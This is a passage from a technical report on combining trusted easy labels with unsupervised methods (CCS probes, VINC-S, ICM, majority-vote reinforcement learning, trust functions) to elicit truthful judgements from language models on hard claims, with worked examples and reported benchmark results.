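Those 16 labels are the main obstacle to using the method here. All the heads already fit the easy labels, so the easy labels can't distinguish between them. The biology group would need to determine whether a few of its hard claims are true.

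DivDis at least keeps that number small by asking for labels where the heads disagree most. In an experiment with pairs of images, one such label was enough, while randomly chosen labels worked reliably with about 32. Lee and colleagues also derive a number of random labels that is always sufficient to pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2(ln 2N + ln(1/δ)) / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. Choosing the better of two heads with 95% confidence requires about 97 labels if Δ is 30 percentage points, and about 880 if Δ is 10 points. With 128 heads and a Δ of 30 points, it requires about 190. As with the choice of anchors, the number of candidates matters much less than how far apart they are.

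The choice of unlabelled items also matters. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied how often the rival feature matched the truth on the unlabelled items. DivDis worked best when the rival feature matched half the time. D-BAT, a similar method that rewards outright disagreement, worked best when the rival feature was always wrong. At other match rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and both methods approached chance as the match rate neared 100%.

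"What a person would believe" is probably right on more than half of the hard biology claims, which is not the best case for either method. The group can't measure how often it is right, so it can't choose a method on that basis.

Benoit and colleagues also found no meaningful gain from training more than two classifiers. Lee and colleagues had found four heads better than two on images with four competing features, though accuracy on the hardest feature was still only 53%. A long list of candidates may therefore contain less variety than its length suggests. If none of them uses the right feature, selecting or weighting them is unlikely to recover it.

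### Minimising a joint loss

A joint loss brings the easy labels into the probe's training. Canavan and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard pairs and the cross-entropy on the easy items, which one can write as

L(θ, b) = L_CCS(hard) + λ · L_CE(easy)

The cross-entropy L_CE is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. It is small when the probe is confidently right and very large when it is confidently wrong. The procedure is:

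1. Normalize the activations of both sets.
2. Choose a label weight λ.
3. Train the probe from several random starts and keep the one with the lowest joint loss.
4. Repeat with other values of λ and compare the results.

The probe's sign doesn't have to be chosen separately, because a reversed probe would misclassify the anchors. It is best to average each loss over its own set. With 2,000 hard pairs and 100 anchors, summing the losses instead would reduce the labels' relative influence by a factor of 20.

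To see what λ does, suppose a truth probe gives the two halves of each hard pair scores of 0.85 and 0.15, while a rival gives them 0.95 and 0.05. Both pairs of scores add up to 1, so only the confidence term counts. It is 0.15² = 0.0225 for the truth probe and 0.05² = 0.0025 for the rival. The rival has the lower loss, so CCS selects it.

On the easy items, the truth probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, so its cross-entropy is 0.105. The rival is as confident as it is on the hard items but is right only half the time, so its cross-entropy is the average of −ln(0.95) and −ln(0.05), or 1.52. The last column of the table shows a different rival, which is right on every easy item and has a cross-entropy of only 0.051.

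| Joint loss | Truth probe | Rival right on half the easy items | Rival right on all easy items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| λ = 0 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.155 | 0.008 |
| λ = 1 | 0.128 | 1.526 | 0.054 |

The truth probe beats the half-right rival once λ exceeds

(0.0225 − 0.0025) / (1.52 − 0.105) ≈ 0.014

A more accurate rival requires a larger weight λ. If the rival is right on 90% of the easy items, the truth probe needs a weight above 0.083. The threshold rises to 0.21 at 95% and 4.1 at 98%. Above about 98.2%, the rival's cross-entropy is lower than the truth probe's, so raising λ increases the rival's lead.

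### Fitting the two sets separately

This example compares only probes that track truth alone or the rival alone. Real training can also combine features, so the rival can win in a way the table doesn't show.

Before the sigmoid is applied, a score of 0.95 is +2.94 and a score of 0.05 is −2.94. Suppose the rival is again right on half the easy items, and the model also has a feature for "the first number is larger", which is always right on the easy items and absent from the biology claims. A probe could add this feature to the rival with a strength of 5.89, twice the rival's. On easy items, the total then favors the correct answer by 8.83 where the rival is right and by 2.94 where it is wrong. The probe gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.95 on every anchor, and its cross-entropy is about 0.026.

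The extra feature contributes nothing on the biology claims, so the probe still tracks the rival there. Its joint loss is 0.0025 + 0.026λ, which is lower than the truth probe's for every λ. The probe learns to compare numbers from the labels, but its outputs on biology don't change.

Easy biology claims would make better anchors in this respect, since they have fewer features that the hard claims lack. Another remedy is to restrict the probe to the leading principal components of the hard pairs. A feature that doesn't vary on the hard items contributes little to those components, so the probe can't easily use it to satisfy the anchors. Penalising large weights may also help, but it can equally limit the probe's use of truth if the model represents truth weakly.

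### Setting the label weight without hard labels

The paper by Canavan and colleagues gives no value for the label weight. A group with hard labels could try several values and keep the one with the highest score, but a group without them needs another way to choose the weight.

The group could choose the smallest weight λ at which the probe does nearly as well on held-out anchors as a probe trained on easy labels alone. This fits the easy labels while leaving the hard items as much influence as possible. Choosing the λ that gives the best result on held-out anchors isn't a good rule, because those anchors are easy items too. It will tend to select a large λ and push the method towards ignoring the hard set.

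The held-out anchors are more informative if they differ in kind from the training anchors. For example, the group might train on number comparisons and hold out easy biology claims. A probe that had only learned to compare numbers would do badly on the biology claims, whatever the value of λ.

The group can also watch how the labels on the hard set change as λ goes from, for example, 0.001 to 10. If they barely change, the exact value of λ doesn't matter much. An abrupt change suggests that training has switched from one concept to another, and the claims whose labels changed are the ones to show an expert. But stable labels don't prove that the probe has found truth, since a rival concept that is right on every anchor also produces stable labels.

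Lee and colleagues report some evidence that easy labels can be enough for this kind of tuning. They tried many combinations of λ₁ and λ₂ on the bird photographs and found that those with the highest accuracy on held-out labelled data also tended to do best on the new data. But they used the standard version of the dataset, in which about 5% of the labelled photographs show a bird on the "wrong" background. Anchors on which a rival is always right contain no such exceptions. DivDis also used labels from the new data to choose its head.

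*Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (2025) also adds a weighted unlabelled loss to a labelled one, but counts only the unlabelled items on which the classifier is confident. This filter protects against noisy guesses, but offers less protection against a prominent rival to truth. In the worked example, a probe that follows the rival is more confident than one that follows truth.

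*FLaG* (2026), a method for detecting false statements in a model's output, fits the labelled data first. It then uses the unlabelled data to update only the part of the score specific to a group of similar items, so that noise doesn't corrupt what it learned from the labels. For a probe, a simple equivalent would be to train on the anchors, then continue with the CCS loss while penalising large departures from the weights learned from the anchors. Choosing the strength of that penalty poses the same problem as choosing λ.

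### Normalizing the easy and hard activations

CCS subtracts the average "Yes" and "No" activations. With two sets of items, the group must decide whether to calculate these averages for each set separately or for both sets together.

Separate averages are usually safer, because the average difference between a "Yes" and a "No" activation may not be the same for number comparisons as for biology claims. Suppose the average differences for the two sets are D apart along the probe's direction, and the group pools 100 easy pairs with 1,900 hard ones. Subtracting the pooled average will leave the easy pairs off-centre by 95% of D and the hard pairs by only 5%. If D is large, the probe will classify nearly all the easy items as "Yes" or nearly all of them as "No", and the cross-entropy will push it away from a direction that may have ranked them correctly.

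Pooling can also create a feature that competes with the one the probe is meant to find. If the CCS loss covers both sets, a feature such as "easy and 'Yes', or hard and 'No'" gives confident, opposite scores to the two halves of every pair. This is the same kind of combined feature as in the experiments with "Banana" and "Shed". Similarly, when Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions in one training set, some of the label-free methods learned to distinguish maths from politics. Subtracting averages separately for each set removes such a feature when the group already knows which set each item belongs to.

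Burns and colleagues normalized each dataset separately when they trained a probe on one and tested it on another. They also rescaled the activations by their average size, which they considered less important. Rescaling each set separately may still help with a joint loss, because otherwise the same weights could produce more confident scores on one set than on the other.

Subtracting separate averages doesn't solve the problem of unbalanced data. Suppose truth adds 1 to the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations when a claim is true and subtracts 1 when it is false. If only 10% of the hard claims are true, the average is −0.8. Subtracting it moves the true claims to 1.8 and the false ones to −0.2. The groups stay the same distance apart, so the AUROC in this direction doesn't change, but a little noise will now push many false claims over the cut-off at zero.

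The group can balance its anchors exactly, since it knows their labels. It could therefore avoid this shift by subtracting the anchors' averages from the hard activations. But this would bring back the error D, so it makes sense only when the anchors closely resemble the hard items in wording and subject.

### VINC-S

A team that included EleutherAI researchers started work on a successor to CCS in spring 2023. The resulting method, VINC-S (variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision), finds a direction in one calculation instead of training a probe step by step.

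It requires several paraphrases of each claim and of its negation. Let w be a direction of length 1. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores along w of the two halves of a contrast pair, each averaged over its paraphrases. VINC-S chooses the w that maximises

α · V + β · P + γ · N + λ · S

| Term | Definition | Reason for including it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V, variance | Var(s⁺) + Var(s⁻) | Scores should spread widely, as confident scores do |
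| P, paraphrase invariance | Minus the average variance among paraphrases of the same statement | Rewording a statement should not change its score |
| N, negation consistency | −2 · Cov(s⁺, s⁻) | A claim and its negation should get opposite scores |
| S, supervision | Proportional to (average score of true anchors − average score of false anchors)² | The direction should separate the labelled items |

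EleutherAI writes σ for the weight of the supervision term, but this report uses λ to match the label weight in the joint loss. Setting λ to zero gives the label-free version, VINC, which *CCS-Lib* uses by default.

Each term is quadratic in w, so the whole objective has the form wᵀAw for a single matrix A. The best direction is the eigenvector of A with the most positive eigenvalue. (An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it.) Like the eigenproblem version of CCS, this calculation needs no random starts. The steps are:

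1. Remove the information that a linear probe could use to tell "Yes" from "No" endings or one paraphrase template from another. The team did this with a method called LEACE.
2. Calculate the four terms and combine them into A.
3. Find the top eigenvector.
4. Choose its sign by the AUROC on labelled examples.
5. Score each claim by s⁺ − s⁻.

The labels must still determine the sign at the end, because S is a square and does not change when "true" and "false" are swapped.

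Two familiar methods are special cases of VINC-S. With only the supervision term, it gives the difference in means, which is the direction from the average false item to the average true one. With only V and N, equally weighted, it gives the principal-component method, because V + N is the variance of s⁺ − s⁻.

The supervision term penalizes a bad rival less than cross-entropy does. A rival that is right on half the anchors has about the same average score on true and false ones, so S is close to zero and neither rewards nor penalizes it. If the rival's label-free terms are large enough, VINC-S still selects it unless λ is large, and a very large λ reduces VINC-S to the difference in means.

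EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the quirky models, which answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. The team trained probes on Alice's easy items and measured their AUROC on Bob's hard ones. These are the averages over all layers, with a standardised format for the paraphrases:

| Method | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Best settings of VINC-S | 0.648 |
| Difference in means (labels only) | 0.63 |
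| Principal-component method | 0.611 |

The best settings all included the variance term and left out negation consistency. They improved on the labels alone by less than 0.02, and the team describes all the effects as small. At the layer the rule selected as the earliest informative one, the settings made little difference as long as the variance term had full weight.

Negation consistency, the original motivation for CCS, lowered the average over all layers. The variance term helped, although the team had suspected it would be useless because it has no logical connection to truth. Paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly. The supervision term helped somewhat, but no more than the variance term and perhaps slightly less. The team concluded that its results "fail to convincingly show appreciable improvements" over the two simpler methods.

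Some of this may be due to the test. The team notes that the contrast pairs put the probe at a position in the text where the models had not been fine-tuned, so their activations there may have been unusual. More importantly for combining easy labels with hard items, the probes trained only on Alice's easy items, so the label-free terms had no access to the hard set. The experiment measured whether those terms improve on labels for the same easy items. It did not test whether unlabelled hard items would have made VINC-S better or worse.

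## Adding easy labels when prompting or training the model

Researchers without access to a model's activations can put the trusted easy labels in the prompt, and those who can fine-tune the model can train it on them. In both cases, the model's own guesses on the hard set soon outnumber the easy labels, so a large part of the design work is keeping those labels influential.

### Starting from trusted labels

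ICM starts from eight random labels, and bootstrapping starts from the model's answers to a prompt without examples. The simplest way to add trusted easy labels to either method is to start from them instead.

Wen and colleagues tested how much the starting labels matter for ICM. They ran the search on TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, starting from random labels, correct labels, or all-wrong labels. They then put the labels from each search into a prompt and measured accuracy on separate test items. Random starts did about as well on average as correct ones, with slightly more variation. Starting from all-wrong labels lowered accuracy moderately.

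Correct seeds therefore made the results a little steadier but hardly more accurate. One reason is that the search can relabel every item, including the seeds, so it can recover from bad seeds but also discard good ones. The stronger logical rule that Shrivastava and colleagues found in the TruthfulQA experiments, which relied on correct labels, may also have helped the search recover.

TruthfulQA is also a poor test of whether seeds can choose between concepts. If truth is by far the most prominent concept, the search will reach it from almost any starting point. Seeds should matter more when another concept is about equally prominent, as when each prompt contains a professor's answer. The seeds were also chosen at random rather than for being easy.

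The number of seeds matters too. With no seeds, ICM performed close to chance because the model had too little context about the task. Starting with a label on every item, either random or from zero-shot prompting, often left the search stuck in a poor solution, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the errors in a large starting set. A hundred anchors would contain few errors, so a group could probably start with many more than eight.

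In bootstrapping, the anchors would replace the model's first round of guesses as prompt examples. Much of the benefit might come from showing the format, as with randomly labelled examples. The anchors also drop out of the prompt in the second round unless the group chooses to keep them.

### Holding the anchors fixed

A fixed anchor stays in the prompt throughout the search, and its label never changes. In ICM, it would affect the score both when the model uses it to predict the hard labels and when the model uses the hard labels to predict the anchor's label.

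The second effect can count against a rival concept. Suppose the search is comparing two labellings of 1,000 hard items. The model gives each label a probability of 0.90 under the true labelling and 0.92 under the rival. The rival's mutual predictability is then higher by

1,000 × ln(0.92/0.90) ≈ 22

Now suppose the model gives each anchor's correct label a probability of 0.9 when the hard items have their true labels, but only 0.5 when they have the rival's. Each anchor raises the true labelling's score relative to the rival's by ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, so 38 anchors are enough to give the true labelling the higher score.

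This fails if the model can predict the anchors from one another. With 50 labelled number comparisons in the prompt, it will probably label the next comparison correctly however the biology claims are labelled. The anchors then don't help choose between labellings of the biology claims, much as a probe can fit the easy labels using a feature that the hard items lack. The group could instead have the model predict each anchor from the hard labels alone.

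Since the seeds in Wen and colleagues' test were neither fixed nor easy, it remains open whether fixed easy anchors would improve ICM.

Qiu and colleagues' theory naturally accommodates fixed labels. When they calculate the coherence of a set of answers, every prediction also depends on a starting context, which can contain labelled examples that stay fixed throughout. To find coherent answers, they use Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks a question and draws a new answer given the current answers to all the others. The fixed labels can still lose influence when they are a small share of the context. For example, 50 fixed labels alongside 1,000 current answers make up less than 5% of the examples.

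In a run on GSM8K, they tied half of the sampling to the initial context to reduce collapse, and accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. They measured accuracy on the same problems the sampler was answering, so the result isn't evidence about new problems. The two figures also don't show how much the tie contributed to the gain. But the technique would suit anchors, which the group could put in the initial context.

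### Training on agreement

Reinforcement learning can use consistency between several attempts at the same problem as a reward. In standard reinforcement learning for maths, the model writes several solutions, a program rewards those that reach the known correct answer, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. If nobody knows the correct answer, the most common answer can take its place, so a solution gets a reward of 1 if it reaches that answer and 0 otherwise.

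The usual training algorithm, GRPO, compares each solution with the others for the same problem. It subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. A positive result makes the solution more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the correct answer is 15, but only two of eight solutions reach it:

| Answer | Number of solutions | Result if 15 is known to be correct | Result with majority vote |
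| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 5 | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| 15 | 2 | +1.73 | −1.29 |
| 18 | 1 | −0.58 | −1.29 |

Using the majority vote makes the correct answer less likely, so the next vote will probably favour 12 by a wider margin. If most solutions had reached 15, using the vote would have had the same effect as using the correct answer.

This feedback can ruin a model when it is repeated over many problems. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three Qwen3 base models (open-weight models from Alibaba) on majority votes. Performance improved at first, then fell quickly after the share of correct votes had already started to decline. Training stayed stable when the researchers left out the problems with wrong votes, which is good evidence that those votes caused the collapse. Leaving out those problems requires knowing the correct answers, so it isn't a remedy.

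Training on majority votes can work quite well until it collapses. The largest of the three models scored 25.4% on average across six maths benchmarks before training, 36.5% after training on votes and 44.6% after training on correct answers. But Wang and colleagues define their goal as the best checkpoint's performance (a checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training). Someone without labels for hard problems would have trouble telling when to stop training. Accuracy on held-out anchors might not give enough warning, since the votes could go wrong on hard problems first.

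Training on the available labels alone is a more useful baseline than the untrained model. An improvement over the untrained model doesn't prove that the model learned anything about correctness from the votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which studies when majority votes can replace verification, notes that gains can also come from spurious rewards or contamination.

Two methods from 2024 combined agreement with outside information. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues train a model to prefer its more common answers to its less common ones, and a semi-supervised variant also uses correct answers where they are available. Deductive Closure Training has a model generate statements that follow from or contradict some starting text, judge which are true, and train on the result. The starting text can come from a trusted source. This would be a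 reason for the biology group to use easy biology claims rather than number comparisons, because established facts about cells may have implications for a disputed mechanism.

### Mixing labelled and unlabelled problems

Three papers found little or no benefit from the obvious way to add labels, which is to reward correct answers on labeled questions and majority answers on the rest.

In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model, and averaged its accuracy over six maths benchmarks. With 1,000 labelled problems alone, it scored 39.4%. Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems with majority votes gave 39.2%. Other consistency rewards, such as one for confident solutions, gave at most 40.0%.

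*GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, reports that labelling 10% of the problems raised majority voting's score from 42.7% to 43.2%. Wang and colleagues labelled a random 20%, which lowered their largest model's score from 36.5% to 35.5% and changed the two smaller models' scores by less than half a point. Training on the labelled 20% alone did better than training on labelled and unlabelled problems together.

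These results make sense if wrong votes cause the damage. A correct label fixes the reward on its own problem, but the model still learns from the wrong votes on all the others. The more successful methods therefore use the labels to decide which votes to trust.

**TraPO** chooses which unlabelled problems to train on by tracking the model's results on each problem during training. In each round, it records the share of solutions that are correct for each labelled problem and the share that agree with the majority for each unlabelled one. After a warm-up on labelled problems only, it trains on the unlabelled problems whose records have the highest cosine similarity to the labelled average.

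Suppose the labelled average over three rounds is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. TraPO would favour an unlabelled problem with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which has a similarity of 0.997, over one with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which has a similarity of 0.71. But agreement can rise from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6 because the model increasingly gives the same wrong answer, and the similarity is then 1. The method relies on such cases being uncommon.

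**GeoMin** instead checks votes with what is in effect a probe on the model's activations, trained on the labels. It records the activations at the end of each labelled solution and models their directions as two clusters, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. It treats a vote on an unlabelled problem as reliable if the solutions that gave the majority answer resemble the correct cluster and the others resemble the incorrect one. The clusters were not separate in the base model, so GeoMin first trains the model on labelled problems only, with extra weight on problems where correct and incorrect solutions look alike.

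Zhu and colleagues compared the two filters. Of the votes TraPO selected, 81.8% were correct, but it found only 12.3% of all the correct votes. For GeoMin, the figures were 89.5% and 88.5%.

The table compares the combinations with their parts. The second row comes from an experiment in which the labelled problems were maths and half the training set was unlabelled questions from other subjects.

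| Average accuracy, % | Labels alone | Best result without labels | Combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues, maths benchmarks | 39.4 | 38.3 | 42.6 |
| Yang and colleagues, other subjects | 52.1 | 53.4 | 56.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues, maths benchmarks | about 46.2 | 42.7 | 47.9 |

All three combinations did better than either of their parts alone. In the first row, the combination did so with only 4,000 training problems, while the method without labels had 45,000.

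The last row also suggests that GeoMin's lead over TraPO comes mostly from better use of the labels. Without its second stage, GeoMin trains only on the labelled problems and scores 46.2%, already above TraPO's 43.8% in the same comparison. The unlabelled problems add 1.7 points. GeoMin also beat a model trained on all the correct answers, which scored 46.7%, but the extra weight on confusing problems may have contributed to that.

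TraPO overstates its most striking result. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, its method averaged 45.6%, compared with 45.5% for ordinary training on 45,000 labelled ones. The abstract says the method won on all benchmarks, but in the paper's results it trailed on AIME 2024 and AMC, two sets of competition problems.

None of these labelled sets resembles a set of easy anchors. Yang and colleagues took the labelled and unlabelled maths problems from the same collection, and Zhu and colleagues used only problems rated 6 or higher for difficulty. The result in the second row is the most encouraging for anchors because the labels helped on subjects they did not cover, although those maths labels were not chosen for being easy.

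### Why easy labels may be less useful in training

Wang and colleagues found that some labels are worth much more than others. They measure the value of a label by how much it changes the GRPO results for a problem's solutions. If A is the list of results with the correct answer and Ã the list with the majority vote, the value is the distance between them:

‖A − Ã‖

In the example with answers 12, 15 and 18, the distance is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7 for eight solutions. If none of the eight had been correct, the label would give them all the same reward of 0, so the model would learn nothing from the problem. The label would only cancel the harmful effect of the vote, and the distance would be 2.8. If the majority had been right, the distance would be zero.

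They also connect this distance to the direction in which training changes the model. In the simplest case, with n solutions, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is

1 − ‖A − Ã‖² / (2n)

A cosine of 1 means the vote changes the model in the same direction as the correct answer would, and −1 means the opposite direction. In the example, the cosine is −0.75.

The most valuable labels are therefore those for problems that the model usually gets wrong but sometimes gets right. The majority answer is probably already right on most easy anchors, so their labels would correct nothing. But what people find easy isn't always easy for a model, and a problem that people can label with certainty but the model usually gets wrong would be an especially good anchor.

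Wang and colleagues built a method called CARE around this idea. It trains two small classifiers, one to predict whether a vote is correct and the other to predict how useful a label would be if the vote is wrong. CARE keeps the votes that look most reliable, requests labels for the doubtful problems where they should help most, and drops the other doubtful problems. With labels on 20% of the problems, it raised the largest model's score to 43.6%, a point below the score from training on all the correct answers. Removing the unlabelled problems lowered performance for all three models, so the selected votes helped beyond what the labels contributed.

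The biology group couldn't copy this procedure, because CARE needs labels on the kind of problems that people find hard. The group could still use easy anchors to train the classifier that judges votes. However, the classifier needs examples of both right and wrong votes, and a very easy set may contain almost no wrong ones.

The same difficulty applies to the method in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026), which has the model solve a few labelled problems and trains a verifier to tell the correct solutions from the incorrect ones. It then fine-tunes the model on the labelled problems and on solutions to unlabelled problems that the verifier classifies as correct with high confidence. If the model solves every labelled problem, there are no incorrect solutions to train the verifier on.

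Outside maths, *DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to check claims against a document by breaking them into smaller questions. It assigns claims to a labelled or an unlabelled group at random, so its labelled claims aren't easier than the rest. For an unlabelled claim, it uses agreement among the model's verdicts in place of one of the rewards that need a correct label. The paper argues that agreement closely tracks correctness when the document is enough to settle the claim, but there may be no such document for a claim about an open question in biology.

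### Combining easy labels with a weaker model's guesses

In the experiments so far, the guesses on unlabelled items came from the model being trained. They can also come from a weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used such guesses, or weak labels, to train a stronger model, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. To stop the student from copying every mistake, they added a confidence loss:

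(1 − α) · CE(p, weak label) + α · CE(p, student's own hardened prediction)

Here p is the probability the student gives to "true", CE is the cross-entropy, and hardening means rounding the student's prediction to "true" or "false". Suppose the weak label is "false" but the student's hardened prediction is "true". While the hardened prediction stays "true", the loss is lowest at p = α. With α = 0.75, the student can keep answering "true", but with α = 0.25, training pushes it towards "false".

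This loss also combines labels with a form of self-consistency. It uses weak labels, which cover the items of interest but are often wrong. Anchors are almost always right, but they cover only easy items. A group with both kinds of label could set α to zero on its anchors, since the student has no good reason to overrule them, and use a positive value elsewhere. The confidence loss can't distinguish a student that is confidently right from one that is confidently following a rival concept.

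Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, use trusted labels to filter weak ones. Their method has four steps:

1. Have the weak model answer questions from a labelled set, and mark each answer as right or wrong.
2. Train a small neural network, the trust function, to predict these marks from the weak model's activations.
3. Have the weak model answer the unlabelled target questions, and keep the answers with the highest trust scores.
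4. Train the stronger model on those answers.

One of their experiments comes close to using easy anchors. The labelled questions were grade-school problems from GSM8K, and the target questions were harder competition problems from MATH. The weak model was Gemma 3 1B, and the student was an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Each trained student learned from 500 MATH problems.

| Training of the student | Accuracy on MATH test problems, % |
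| --- | --- |
| None | 45.8 |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 43.0 |
| Weak labels with the highest model confidence | 41.3 |
| Weak labels with the highest trust scores | 51.1 |
| Correct labels | 51.7 |

Without the easy labels, training on the weak model's answers hurt the student, even when the researchers used only the most confident ones. With the easy labels, the student recovered about 89% of the gain from training on correct labels. This is direct evidence that labels on easier problems can identify which guesses to trust on harder ones.

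A second experiment trained the trust function on MATH and applied it to OMNI-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. The filter helped less there, and only about 69% of the selected labels were correct. The weak model had 1.7 billion parameters and the student had 8 billion. On AIME competition problems, the student scored 26.6% with filtered labels, 26.0% with randomly chosen labels, and 27.4% with correct labels.

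Neither experiment shows that the combination beats easy labels alone, because the comparisons don't include a student trained directly on the easier problems. That student might have been a strong baseline, given how well easy training data worked for Hase and colleagues.

Having too few labels could also be an obstacle. In tests on chess puzzles, a trust function trained on 100 labelled examples predicted which of the weak model's moves were correct with an AUROC of 0.76. The AUROC rose to 0.84 with 1,000 examples and 0.96 with 50,000. A few dozen anchors would probably give a rather unreliable filter.

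Changing the task format lowered AUROC more than changing the dataset did. Trust functions trained on one collection of multiple-choice questions averaged an AUROC of 0.92 on five others. Trust functions trained on chess reached only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions. Transfer between number comparisons and biology claims falls somewhere between these two cases, because the two tasks can share a true-or-false format but have little else in common.

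The filter also tends to select easier items. In chess, where every puzzle has a difficulty rating, the puzzles it kept had lower ratings than a random sample. This doesn't explain all of the filter's advantage, since random puzzles of matching difficulty didn't help the two largest students. But a biology group using such a filter should expect it to discard many of the hardest claims, and should check how many of them remain before training.

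## Does the combination beat either source alone?

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, comparing easy labels, label-free methods and combinations of the two on the same hard items. The combinations helped in some cases but not reliably, and in the clearest numerical comparison they did worse than easy labels alone.

The researchers chose tasks that each lack one of three convenient properties of standard benchmarks: roughly balanced training sets, a definite answer for every item, and no common feature more prominent than truth. A month earlier, an overlapping team had found that bootstrapping nearly matched golden labels on several datasets, but Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues acknowledged that those results came from these idealised conditions.

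### The methods under comparison

| What the method learns from | Methods |
| --- | --- |
| Hard items without labels | CCS, the principal component, ensembles weighted by consensus, bootstrapped prompting |
| Easy labels | A probe trained on number comparisons |
| Both | A joint loss, ensembles weighted by easy labels |
| Neither (baselines) | Zero-shot prompting, prompts with random labels, a random probe |
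| Correct labels for the hard items (ceilings) | A supervised probe, prompts with golden labels |

The joint loss adds the CCS loss on hard pairs to the cross-entropy loss on easy items, and the ensembles weight many candidate directions. Only the joint loss and the principal-component ensemble meaningfully combine the two sources. The ensemble that weights random directions by easy labels barely does, since it uses the hard items for little more than subtracting averages.

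Adding other collections of simple true and false statements to the number comparisons gave similar results in preliminary runs on GSM8K.

Most experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. The test with unanswerable questions used the 70B version, and one of the tests on unbalanced data used both. With every method, the model had to judge each item without first writing out its reasoning. Only the ceilings could use information about which distracting features were present, how many training items were true, or which items had an answer.

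The comparison slightly favours the label-free probes, because the researchers used the test labels to choose those probes' signs, while the easy-label probe and the combinations got theirs from the easy labels. This advantage could matter where a probe is close to chance, but it can't explain a combination losing to easy labels alone.

### A professor's opinion

The first task gave the model a GSM8K problem with two solutions, one correct and one incorrect, and asked whether the first was better. The researchers then added one distracting feature at a time, always attached to a randomly chosen solution:

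- the user mentions being unsure and reports the answer that "a professor" gave, which matches that solution;
- the solution has altered punctuation, such as exclamation marks in place of full stops;
- the solution is in the past or future tense instead of the present.

The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with altered punctuation and within 2 points with altered tense. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion lowers accuracy the most because the model represents it most strongly.

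A 10-point drop can mean that a method quite often follows the professor regardless of the mathematics. The professor is right half the time, so a method that always followed him would score 50%. If a method normally scores 80% but follows him on a third of the problems, it scores 70%.

This setup extends the experiments with Alice's opinions by Farquhar and colleagues, who tested only label-free methods and a supervised probe. The new result is that easy labels don't offer dependable protection either. That makes sense, because nobody expresses an opinion in the number comparisons. Suppose a probe's score is

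t · (truth) + c · (agreement with the professor)

The second part is zero on the easy items, so the labels can keep t large but don't affect c. When the professor is wrong about a problem, the probe gives the right answer only if t is larger than c. In the joint loss, only the CCS term affects c directly, and it rewards confident scores whether they come from truth or from agreement.

### Political statements and offensive comments

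Planted features are artificial, so the researchers also used datasets in which two features compete naturally. One of these, LIAR, contains statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for factual accuracy and political stance. They ran every method twice, once with a prompt asking whether the statement was left-wing and once with a prompt asking whether it was factually correct.

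When the prompt was about politics, the labels from all the methods matched political stance, as intended. When it was about facts, the labels still matched political stance better than factual accuracy, except for those from ensembles of principal components. A researcher who had tested only the political prompt would have thought all the methods worked well on this dataset.

The exception is the best result for the combinations. CCS and the easy-label probe both followed political leaning, but an ensemble that used the hard items and the easy labels did not. The ensemble's weighting plausibly explains this. Political leaning should not help with comparing numbers, so a direction for it should have an AUROC near 0.5 on the easy set. A direction for truth with an AUROC of 0.8 would get about 20 times as much weight. Even if scores along the political direction were spread four times as widely,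 the truth direction would still have about five times the influence.

But the easy labels may not be the reason. The exception applies to principal-component ensembles generally, including the version that sets its weights by consensus and uses no easy labels. Using components beyond the most prominent one was apparently enough to avoid political leaning. To establish that the labels helped, one would have to show that the ensemble is more accurate with easy-label weights than with consensus weights.

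A method can also avoid tracking political leaning and still judge facts poorly. For example, its labels might match political stance only 52% of the time but match the facts only 56% of the time.

Ensembles of random directions did not have the same success. A random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space picks up a little of every feature, and it picks up the most from features along which activations vary widely. Probably none of the random directions separated truth from political leaning, so changing their weights would have made little difference.

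The second natural test used Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from a news site. Each item paired a comment with a claim about it, such as "This comment is toxic" or "This comment is sexually explicit". The correct answer depends on whether the comment fits that description, not on whether what it says is true.

When the claims were about sexual explicitness, almost every method, this time including the principal-component ensembles, produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The only exception was bootstrapped prompting, which uses no outside labels. Number comparisons give no obvious reason to prefer one kind of offensiveness over the other. A few labelled comments that were clearly toxic but not explicit, or explicit but not toxic, would have been more relevant.

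The method that avoided the distraction on one dataset failed on the other, even though the prompt for each plainly stated which property the researchers wanted.

### Training sets with few true or few false items

When failures are rare, nearly every item in the training set will belong to the same class. Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of this imbalance first on GSM8K, with training sets that ranged from all incorrect to all correct.

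At either extreme, subtracting the averages should remove the difference between true and false. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues point out in a LessWrong post on the work that even a probe trained on correct labels would then fail.

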